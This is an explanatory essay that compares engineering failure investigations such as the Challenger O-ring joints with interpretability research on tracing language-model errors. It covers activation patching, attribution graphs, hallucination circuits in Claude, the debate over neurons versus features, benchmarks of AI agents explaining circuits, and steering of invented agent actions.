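The design of the joint rested on an earlier mistake. Thiokol's analysis predicted that the pressure of ignition would push the metal surfaces together and squeeze the O-rings tighter. In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the surfaces instead bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches. Engineers called this joint rotation.

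A single test exposed the error, but people disagreed about what the result meant. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the joint's rotation would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol were still arguing about how far the joint opened, and they had not finished a test to settle it when Challenger flew.

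Rotation mattered most for the second O-ring, the backup. By 1982 managers at Marshall had accepted that this ring might not seal once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure, and NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup. Many of the same people still counted on the second ring to seal. In February 1985 a top-level pre-launch review accepted the erosion partly because of "redundancy".

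### What the erosion model left out

The predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches applied only if the first O-ring sealed. Hot gas hits a sealed ring in a narrow jet, but it flows around an unsealed ring for longer and wears it away much faster. On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a booster nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum and about 2.4 times a revised prediction of 0.070 inches.

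NASA blamed the failure on the leak check, in which technicians blew air into the joint before launch to check that the ring was in place. At the pressure they had used, the putty could hide a bad ring. NASA therefore doubled the pressure for later nozzle joints, as it had already done for the joints between sections. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of NASA's booster program, why the failed prediction had not also made the analysis of the joints between sections suspect. Mulloy replied that their leak checks already used the higher pressure. The higher pressure addressed only one of at least two reasons why a ring might not seal.

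As the joint opened, the rubber O-ring had to spring back to stay in contact with the metal, and cold rubber springs back slowly. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, the rubber kept contact at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes. The Presidential Commission lists the joint temperature for Challenger's last launch as 31°F, compared with 53°F for the coldest earlier launch.

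The flight records contained a warning too. On the evening before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. Including the flights without damage would have shown damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. A joint in the right booster failed the next day.

### Cracks in the turbine blades

Feynman found similar reasoning in the shuttle's main engines, where blades in the high-pressure fuel pumps were cracking. The original rule required two sample engines to each run for twice as long as NASA meant to allow in service. When NASA applied the rule to the pumps, the earliest known crack had appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit.

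The response to objections that the safety factor of two had been lost was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Inspectors had found the crack at 1,375 seconds but had last seen the blades intact at 1,100 seconds, so it could have started at any time in between. Some later tests did produce cracks at 1,150 seconds.

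NASA then argued that a blade failed only if it broke, not if it cracked. It reasoned that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights and replace the blades. This resembles damage tolerance, the approach that lets airplanes fly with cracks, and Feynman granted that the conclusion might be true. But the evidence for slow growth was that three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and no blade had broken off. Nobody had the tested materials and known crack-growth models needed to justify flying with cracks.

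### Unsupported and incomplete mechanisms

The bladder effect and the erosion model were different kinds of mistake. Nobody had shown that the bladder effect existed, and the readings contradicted it. The erosion model was incomplete, but the holes in the putty and the jets were real.

The leak checks gave good evidence for Thiokol's explanation of the erosion. Higher test pressure blew more holes in the putty, and damage became more common. In the first nine flights, only one of the joints between sections had shown damage. After NASA raised the test pressure for those joints to 200 psi, more than half of the flights had damage there. In the nozzle joints, damage or leakage rose from 12 percent of flights to 56 percent and then to 88 percent as the test pressure went up in two steps. Thiokol had found a cause of the erosion but not what determined whether the ring would seal, and the commission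 concluded that neither Thiokol nor NASA fully understood how the joint worked.

An unsupported mechanism should be fairly easy to catch. Engineers can look for evidence of it beyond the anomaly it is meant to explain, and for an observation that would distinguish it from rival explanations. At Macondo, a leak in the cement would have produced too much fluid, pressure that returned after every bleed-off, and a final reading near 1,400 psi, and all three were observed. Some arithmetic before the test, or a repeat with the spacer flushed out, would probably have been enough to expose the mistaken explanation.

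Those questions would not have led anyone to reject the erosion model. The process it described was real, and its predictions were correct until April 1985. In the joints between sections, erosion never exceeded the 0.053 inches measured in 1981. But the model assumed that the rings would seal, and its correct predictions all came from rings that had, so they were no evidence about a ring that failed to seal.

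To expose an incomplete mechanism, engineers have to test its assumptions. For the O-rings, that meant firing hot gas at slow-sealing rings at the lowest temperature at which the Shuttle might launch, and accounting for scatter when calculating the margin. It also meant treating the 0.171 inches of erosion as a failed prediction for every joint of that type. For the turbine blades, it meant growing cracks until the blades broke, and counting all the samples instead of only the one that lasted longest. Engineers needed no new test to find the error about joint rotation, because they had measured the rotation four years before the first flight.

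## How an AI misbehavior is traced to features and circuits

Once researchers know an input that triggers an anomaly in a language model, they can repeat the anomaly as often as they like, changing one activation at a time, which nobody could do at Macondo or Thiokol. But even a short answer involves millions of activations, most of which have nothing to do with the anomaly. Researchers usually narrow these down to a few possible causes and then test those by experiment.

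### From an odd output to a suspect

Take an invented example, in which a model completes "The bug in your code is a sneaky little" with "goblin". The researchers first turn the oddity into something they can measure, such as how strongly the model prefers "goblin" to an ordinary word at that point:

d = (score for "goblin") − (score for "mistake")

Researchers then look for an input that is as similar as possible but on which the model behaves normally. For example, it might complete "The bug in your code is a simple little" with "mistake". Because the two prompts differ by only one word, that word must cause any difference in activations between the two runs. If the contrasting prompt were unrelated, such as a recipe, nearly all the activations would differ and the comparison would be useless.

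The choice of contrast also limits what the researchers can find, because anything that encourages goblin mentions equally in both runs cancels out. This pair could reveal how "sneaky" leads to "goblin", but not why the model mentions goblins so often in general.

Next, the researchers split the activations into parts, such as attention heads, neurons or features, and work out how much each part contributes to the output. The most direct way is activation patching. They run the normal prompt, replace one part's activation with its value from the odd run, and calculate how much of the difference comes back:

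share recovered = (d_patched − d_normal) / (d_odd − d_normal)

Suppose d is 3 with the odd prompt and −1 with the normal one, and patching a single neuron raises it from −1 to 2. The share recovered is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 75 percent, so this neuron is a likely cause. Patching another neuron in an earlier layer raises d from −1 to 1, a share of 50 percent. The two shares add up to 125 percent, possibly because the earlier neuron works partly by activating the later one, so that both shares include the same effect.

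Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying normal activations into the odd run to see whether "goblin" disappears. The two tests can give different results if the model has two separate routes to "goblin". Restoring either route brings the word back, but removing only one may change very little, so someone who tried only removal might wrongly conclude that neither route matters.

Patching a million features one by one would take a million runs, so researchers often estimate the effects first. For every part at once, software can compute a slope, which is how fast d changes as that part's activation changes slightly. The estimated effect of patching is then

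change in d ≈ (a_odd − a_normal) × slope

where a is the activation. If the first neuron's activation is 5 in the odd run and 1 in the normal run, and the slope is 0.6, the estimate is 2.4. The true change was 3. The estimate is off because it assumes that d responds in a straight line, which is rarely quite true of a neural network. Researchers therefore use it to draw up a shortlist, and patch only the parts on the list.

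So far the researchers know which parts matter for one pair of prompts. To propose a cause, they work out what each part responds to and what it promotes, then predict its effects on other prompts. If the neuron responds to a mischievous tone and promotes the names of creatures, steering with it should make the model mention goblins in response to a dull prompt. Ablating it should remove goblins from responses to prompts the researchers have not yet examined.

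### A substitute model that is easier to read

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a version of this procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They thought individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to label, so they trained a cross-layer transcoder to approximate the output of the model's MLPs using 30 million features. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features can stand in for a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives.

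This substitute model is imperfect. For each prompt, the researchers calculate what the features fail to reproduce and add it back:

MLP output = (contributions of the features) + error

With the error terms included, the substitute matches Claude on that prompt. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size indicates how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers also copy Claude's attention patterns (which earlier words each attention head draws on) and hold them fixed. They can therefore see that information moved from one word to another, but not why a head drew on that earlier word.

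They draw an attribution graph from the substitute, a diagram of which features activated which others on the way to the output. They then remove the weak links and group related features by hand. One graph shows how Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

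The graph describes the substitute model, and Claude could in principle reach the same answer another way, so Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should not have produced that answer.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment isn't evidence, because the researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. They consider changes in Claude's output the most important check. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results.

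The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes. Selecting cases this way is reasonable when the aim is to show that certain mechanisms exist. But someone investigating an anomaly has to work with the prompt that caused it, and at that rate the method would usually not give them satisfying insight.

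A failed search for a feature can also be hard to interpret. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the rhyming word active before the line began, a sign of planning, in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

### Why Claude made up a paper

The case in Anthropic's study closest to an explained anomaly is a hallucination, false information that a model makes up. Developers first train a language model to continue text, and a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" is likely to continue with a sport. Given that sentence outside its usual chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with pickleball, although it had no information about him. Later training teaches the model to decline to guess. When the researchers asked in a chat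 which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

In the attribution graph for this apology, features for sports push toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that respond to almost any user-assistant chat activate the "can't answer" group, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further. Claude therefore declines by default and can answer only when something switches that group off.

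For a question about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. Claude then answers "Basketball".

A switch of this kind can go wrong if it responds to a familiar name when the model lacks the particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Claude declined to answer. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson.

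The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly:

| Question | What the researchers changed | What Claude then did |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activated the "known answer" features | Named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppressed the "known answer" features | Sometimes gave a doubtful reply such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activated the "unknown name" features | Did not decline, which the researchers had not expected |
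| A paper by Josh Batson | Activated the "known answer" features | Made up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppressed the "known answer" features strongly | Eventually declined |

Most published circuits describe something a model does correctly and may not reproduce its mistakes. Here, though, the researchers prevented an actual mistake by suppressing its proposed cause. They had also identified the features on a different question, about a basketball player. The bladder effect at Macondo had no such independent support.

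The evidence is weaker on how much of the cause the researchers found. To get interesting effects, they generally had to activate features much more strongly than the original prompts did, and they concluded that they had found only part of the cause. An effect at that strength does not show that the features have the same effect at their original strength. Activating the "unknown name" features also did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, as the simplest version of the account predicts it would.

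An engineer would next want to test Claude on many names of varying fame and plot how often it makes something up at each level of "known answer" activation. The plot would also show whether there is a level below which Claude reliably declines to answer. Developers could then begin to calculate when the failure will occur. The hallucination study covers only a few individual questions, which is enough to suggest what to plot.

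### Tracing without a substitute

Later work has tried to do without the transcoder. Every neuron in an MLP has a fixed output direction, and when it is active it adds that direction, multiplied by its activation, to the running list. So, apart from a constant that some models include,

MLP output = (contributions of the neurons)

with no error term. Researchers who trace a behavior through neurons are studying the model's own parts and have no second model to train. Whether they can make sense of what they find is another matter.

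Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a circuit made of MLP neurons needs no more components than one made of sparse autoencoder features. They built a tracing method that ranks neurons using slopes, much like the estimate in the goblin example. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a grammar task, few enough for a person to examine.

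A feature can have a convincing label and still have little effect when researchers steer it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change behavior. If the result holds up, investigators could discard features that are unlikely to change behavior before testing them.

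### Neurons or features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders became standard because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, known as superposition, is that there are more concepts than neurons, so multiple concepts are represented by the same neuron. If this explanation is right, the mixture in any one neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

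Separating a model's activity into features with a sparse autoencoder loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true but that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well.

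In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked on some of the original evidence for superposition, argued that the field had taken this detour for a bad reason. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now attributes InceptionV1's muddled neurons to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the same size and data, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. He says the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

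Cammarata made a similar claim about language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he estimated that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function and another 7 percent have two related functions, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

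He argues that much of what still looks like a mixture is ordinary growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

Other researchers objected at once. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, gives three responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall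 picture. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that his team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical safety problems.

Potts's objection was fair in October, when the evidence on language models was mostly preliminary. The following month, Cammarata's colleagues published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Using only a description, a second language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, looks little like random text.

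In a harder test, similar to patching, the researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a language model had simulated from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much of what a neuron contributes, but miss about a quarter of it even where they work best.

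Tigges and colleagues also found that ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations increased the model's average prediction error by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that investigators can usually concentrate on the few strong activations. But Bushnaq had warned that average error changes little even when a method misses many of a model's features, and a rare anomaly could depend on the missed features. Tigges and colleagues also write that some neurons really do have several unrelated roles.

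In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. In a small Llama model, for instance, one neuron is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John".

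In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

These results weaken the claim that neurons are arbitrary mixtures. They do much less to answer Hilton's objection, because labeling every neuron doesn't explain how neurons work together. Similarly, the designers of the Aloha airplane understood how a single crack grows but didn't anticipate the effect of many cracks acting together. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

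For an investigator, the better unit is the one that gives the right answer about a particular anomaly, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The main advantage of neurons is that they need no additional training. Readable labels alone should not decide which unit is better, since some methods find plausible features even in untrained networks.

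### How much of the work AI agents can do

Labeling parts and testing the labels takes people a long time, which is a serious problem if developers want to explain more than a few anomalies. Software has sped up the search for a circuit's components by automating patching or using gradients, but explaining what each component does is still mostly manual work.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take over the work of explaining circuits. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 small transformers that other researchers built to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the right explanation of each of the 163 components is known in advance. If tested on a famous circuit instead, an agent might remember the published answer.

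The agent receives a circuit and examples of its inputs and outputs, then examines one component at a time. It observes the component's activations, proposes a role, plans an experiment such as an ablation or a patch, writes and runs the code, and decides whether the result supports the proposal. If not, it proposes another role. At the end, it assigns each component to one of five categories, describes the component's role, and infers what the whole circuit does.

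| Model behind the agent | Components in the right category | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Circuits whose task it identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores make the agents look more capable than they are, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category. An agent that always chose that category would score 44 percent. The descriptions better show whether an agent understood a component, and even the best model's descriptions were, on average, only slightly better than partly correct.

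The agents also had an easier job than a real investigator because Khan and colleagues gave them the circuits, which contained two components on average. Khan and colleagues then tested the agents on a more realistic case, a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight of the ten correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Other researchers had already published an analysis of that circuit, so the agents may have partly relied on their memory of it.

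The stronger models' initial guesses usually fit what they had observed. These models failed more often when testing a guess, because the plan was incomplete, the code crashed, or they never reached a clear result. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but barely half of its code ran. All four models are older than the best ones available by the end of 2026, and newer models' code will probably crash less often.

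Better code will not by itself produce better experiments. Suppose an agent proposes that an attention head copies the largest number in a list, and ablating the head makes the answer wrong. The agent might take this as support, but if the largest number is also the last, the same thing would happen if the head copied the last number. To distinguish the two hypotheses, the agent would have to move the largest number away from the end of the list and check which number the head copies.

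## Whether the explanation accounts for the failure itself

Most published circuits describe correct behavior, so an investigator needs to know whether they also explain a model's mistakes. The O-ring erosion model, for comparison, did not cover rings that failed to seal.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Researchers have studied one circuit especially closely. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the other name 99.3 percent of the time.

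Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which mainly do three things:

1. Some heads detect that John appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to turn later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other attention head with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. The model then scored the right name 3.10 higher than the wrong one on average, compared with 3.56 for the full model, a faithfulness of 87 percent.

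These three steps always produce the right name if nothing interferes with them, so they do not explain why GPT-2 small sometimes chooses John. The average score is not much help either, because mistakes are so rare that they hardly affect it.

Knowing how a model succeeds can still suggest ways to make it fail. Because the circuit detects a repeated name, Wang and colleagues wrote passages that repeated both names, and the model's error rate rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit. The result also does not explain the model's mistakes on ordinary prompts, which repeat only one name.

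uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the individual prompts on which the circuit and the full model differed most. Many of the worst were harmless sentences in which the gift was a kiss or a necklace. The gift should make no difference to the three steps, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

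### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits on the model's own mistakes. They divided the prompts according to whether the full model had answered correctly, and calculated two figures:

- **Correct agreement** is the share of the model's right answers for which the circuit gives the same answer.
- **Error agreement** is the share of the model's own mistakes for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. If the circuit gives the right answer or makes a different mistake, that counts as a disagreement.

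They used the name task and a programming task in which a small four-layer model reads a Python function and predicts the next entry in its docstring, the note describing what the function does. They also used six settings from a public benchmark in which larger models answer science questions or do subtraction. Some circuits were made by hand, and others came from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning.

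The table shows some of the results for the name and docstring tasks. To run a circuit alone, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with either averages (mean ablation) or activations from another prompt.

| Task | Circuit | Replacement | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Made by hand | Averages | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names | ACDC | Averages | 97.3% | 11.8% |
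| Names | EAP-IG | Averages | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Names | Edge Pruning | Averages | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Names | EAP-IG | Another prompt | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Docstrings | Made by hand | Averages | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstrings | Made by hand | Another prompt | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstrings | EAP-IG | Averages | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Under mean ablation, the four circuits for the name task matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of GPT-2 small's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. The task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would match half of the errors, and a circuit that fails to match an error has chosen the right name. These circuits are therefore more like corrected versions of GPT-2 small than explanations of it. An investigator who ran one on a mistake the model had made would usually get the right name instead of the mistake.

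A single overall figure hides the problem:

overall agreement = (1 − e) × correct agreement + e × error agreement

where e is the model's error rate. In one of the study's test sets, GPT-2 small made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so e is 0.87 percent. On this set, the handmade circuit had a correct agreement of 99.34 percent and an error agreement of 14.22 percent. It matched about 25,605 of the 25,775 right answers and 32 of the 225 errors, which makes 98.6 percent overall. A circuit that matched every right answer and not a single error would score 99.1 percent.

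### When the gap narrows

Not every circuit shows this gap. On the docstring task, the EAP-IG circuit matched a slightly larger share of the model's errors than of its correct answers, even though there were 14 possible answers. But a narrow gap can also mean that the circuit matches the model less well overall. When Zhang and colleagues changed the replacement activations for the handmade docstring circuit, the gap shrank from 41 points to 8, mostly because the circuit matched fewer of the model's correct answers.

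Errors are rare, so an automated method has few of them to work with when it chooses a circuit's parts, but this can explain at most part of the gap. When Google's Gemma-2 model answered hard science questions, 38 percent of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. A circuit with 1 percent of the model's connections still matched 80.3 percent of right answers but only 54.4 percent of wrong ones. On the name task, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight when ACDC chose the circuit. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3 to 37.0 percent on errors but fell from 98.7 to 91.0 percent on right answers. Because right answers are much more common, that circuit would disagree with the model more often overall.

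Another possible reason is that a model's mistakes are often near ties, in which the wrong answer scores only slightly higher than the right one. Even a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse a near tie. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that the model had preferred by about the same margin.

This accounted for some of the gaps in the larger models. In one circuit for Meta's Llama-3.1, correct agreement on hard science questions was 80.0 percent overall but 46.7 percent on the matched questions, below the error agreement of 54.9 percent. On the name task, however, every circuit still had a gap. For the handmade circuit under mean ablation, correct agreement on the matched prompts was 94.9 percent and error agreement was 14.8 percent. That circuit reproduces near ties well when the model answers correctly, so it must be missing something that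 pushes the model toward the wrong name.

### Restoring the missing parts

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the handmade circuit had left out. They tried adding attention heads at particular positions in the sentence and kept 63 additions that helped the circuit reproduce errors without losing many right answers. They tested the extended circuit on the 26,000 prompts, which they had not used in the search.

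| Circuit | Right answers matched (of 25,775) | Errors matched (of 225) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25,605 (99.34%) | 32 (14.22%) | 98.6% |
| Extended | 25,499 (98.93%) | 169 (75.11%) | 98.7% |

Error agreement rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, but overall agreement barely changed. Overall agreement alone would have given almost no reason to prefer the extended circuit.

Making the circuit bigger does not by itself explain the improvement, since random additions with the same structure produced error agreements of 17 to 41 percent. Biasing the original circuit toward the repeated name was not enough either, as it raised error agreement to only 20 percent with the same loss of right answers. The additions make the explanation much less compact, since the original circuit had only 26 heads. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points,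 exceeding the half-point limit the researchers had set.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed, and Zhang and colleagues traced how these errors arose. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. The right answer is Sara, but GPT-2 small predicts Courtney. Information about the bone alters the signal that inhibition heads send to the name-movers, which then copy the wrong name. When the researchers patched the altered signals into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts.

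They also replaced the information that the added heads took from the gift with information from a version of the sentence about a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they held the output of the inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the gift's influence passes through these heads. Five heads in the first layer are another cause. They alter how the model represents the right name, which makes it harder for later heads to retrieve. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the errors.

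The original explanation was therefore incomplete but partly correct. It had identified heads that do choose the name, and those heads also produce many of the wrong answers when they receive different signals. It left out the influence of the gift, which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had already suspected from the examples with kisses and necklaces. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of a word like "bone" disturbs the inhibition heads, so nobody can use the circuit to list the gifts that will cause errors. The researchers regard error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation, because a circuit could give the same wrong answer as the model for a different reason.

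### Predicting a failure without fixing it

An investigator may want to predict a failure, fix it or explain it, and each requires different evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow a ladder of three questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to a failure, they are roughly:

- Does some activation go together with the failure? A yes is enough to predict it.
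- Does changing the activation change how often the failure happens? A yes offers a way to fix it.
- Would changing the activation have prevented this particular failure? An explanation of a single case has to answer this.

Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence for one answer does not establish the next. Two correlated variables may share a common cause, and an intervention that works on average may work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

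Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts from the name task. It failed on 42 of the 45 in which the gift was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. (The model had to write the right name, not just rank it above the other name, so in some failures it may have written another word altogether.) A sparse autoencoder feature labeled as standing for cryptographic keys was on average 56 times as active in the failures as in the successes. This correlation makes it plausible that the model confused door keys with encryption keys and lost track of the names, but does not establish it.

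Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this idea by ablating the feature. If it caused the failures, the model should have done better without it, but its correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two. When they repeated the analysis on five random samples of prompts, the feature was the best predictor of failure in only one, while the trouble with "the keys" appeared in every sample. The word does affect the model, but the feature with the convincing label was probably a by-product of processing it.

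Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found the same split with false answers to trivia questions. In the larger of their seven models, probes could predict somewhat better than chance whether an answer would be wrong. The researchers then steered each model along the probe's direction at six strengths, but this corrected none of the wrong answers. They changed only one layer at one position, so a broader intervention might have done better. The models may also never have learned many of the answers, in which case steering could not have supplied them.

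Locating a cause may not show how to fix the problem either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that a standard method for finding where a model stores a fact gave no insight into which MLP layer researchers should edit to replace that fact.

### Fixing a failure without explaining it

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a failure closer to the ones developers care about in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, they gave the model a list of the actions available on the page and told it to choose from the list, but it often invented an action instead. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, when it could have clicked on "Shop". Of the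 2,071 actions the model took in 300 episodes, 32.6 percent were invented.

A probe could predict the failure before the model had written anything, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80. This means that if someone picks one invented action and one valid action at random, the probe gives the invented one the higher score four times out of five. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect probe 1, so this probe is informative but far from reliable.

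Aghzal and colleagues also steered the model, using a probe trained at a slightly later point, where the model begins to name the page element. At the best strength, steering turned 85 percent of the invented actions into valid ones and 7 percent of the valid actions into invented ones. Without steering, about 33 of every 100 actions would be invented. If a developer steered every action, about 28 of those would become valid and about 5 of the 67 valid ones would become invented, leaving roughly 10 invented actions.

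At these rates, steering would break more actions than it fixes if fewer than about 8 percent of actions were invented. Doubling the steering strength broke 97 percent of the valid actions and fixed none of the invented ones. The researchers probably steered only 41 invented actions, since the fix rates they report for this test are all multiples of 1/41.

The researchers had much less success finding which parts of the model were responsible. They amplified each MLP and added noise to each attention head, one at a time, to see which changes would make the model invent actions. Some did, but the results were often gibberish, whereas without these changes the model invented sensible labels, such as "Search", that were not on the page. The researchers then tried changing many combinations of components. The best combination tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved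 that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed only 8.9 percent of the invented actions and broke 2.4 percent of the valid ones.

The researchers could steer the model without knowing what caused the failure because they built the steering direction from labeled examples. They needed only activations from invented and valid actions and a line separating the two groups. Pushing an activation across that line may change several processes at once, so Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation of the mechanism.

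The usual method for finding a cause also needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the goblin prompts, which differed by only one word. Aghzal and colleagues could not make such pairs reliably. When they deleted the chosen action from the list, the model invented an action in only 38 percent of cases. By the next step, the original and altered runs usually chose different actions and were often on quite different pages.

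They did establish that the list of actions matters, since scrambling the model's representation of it made the model much less likely to write "Search" as an invented action. But they could not say which feature of a list led the model to invent something. The model also did not always depend on the list. In about half of the valid steps, it had already used the same element earlier in the task and could recover it from the record of its past actions.

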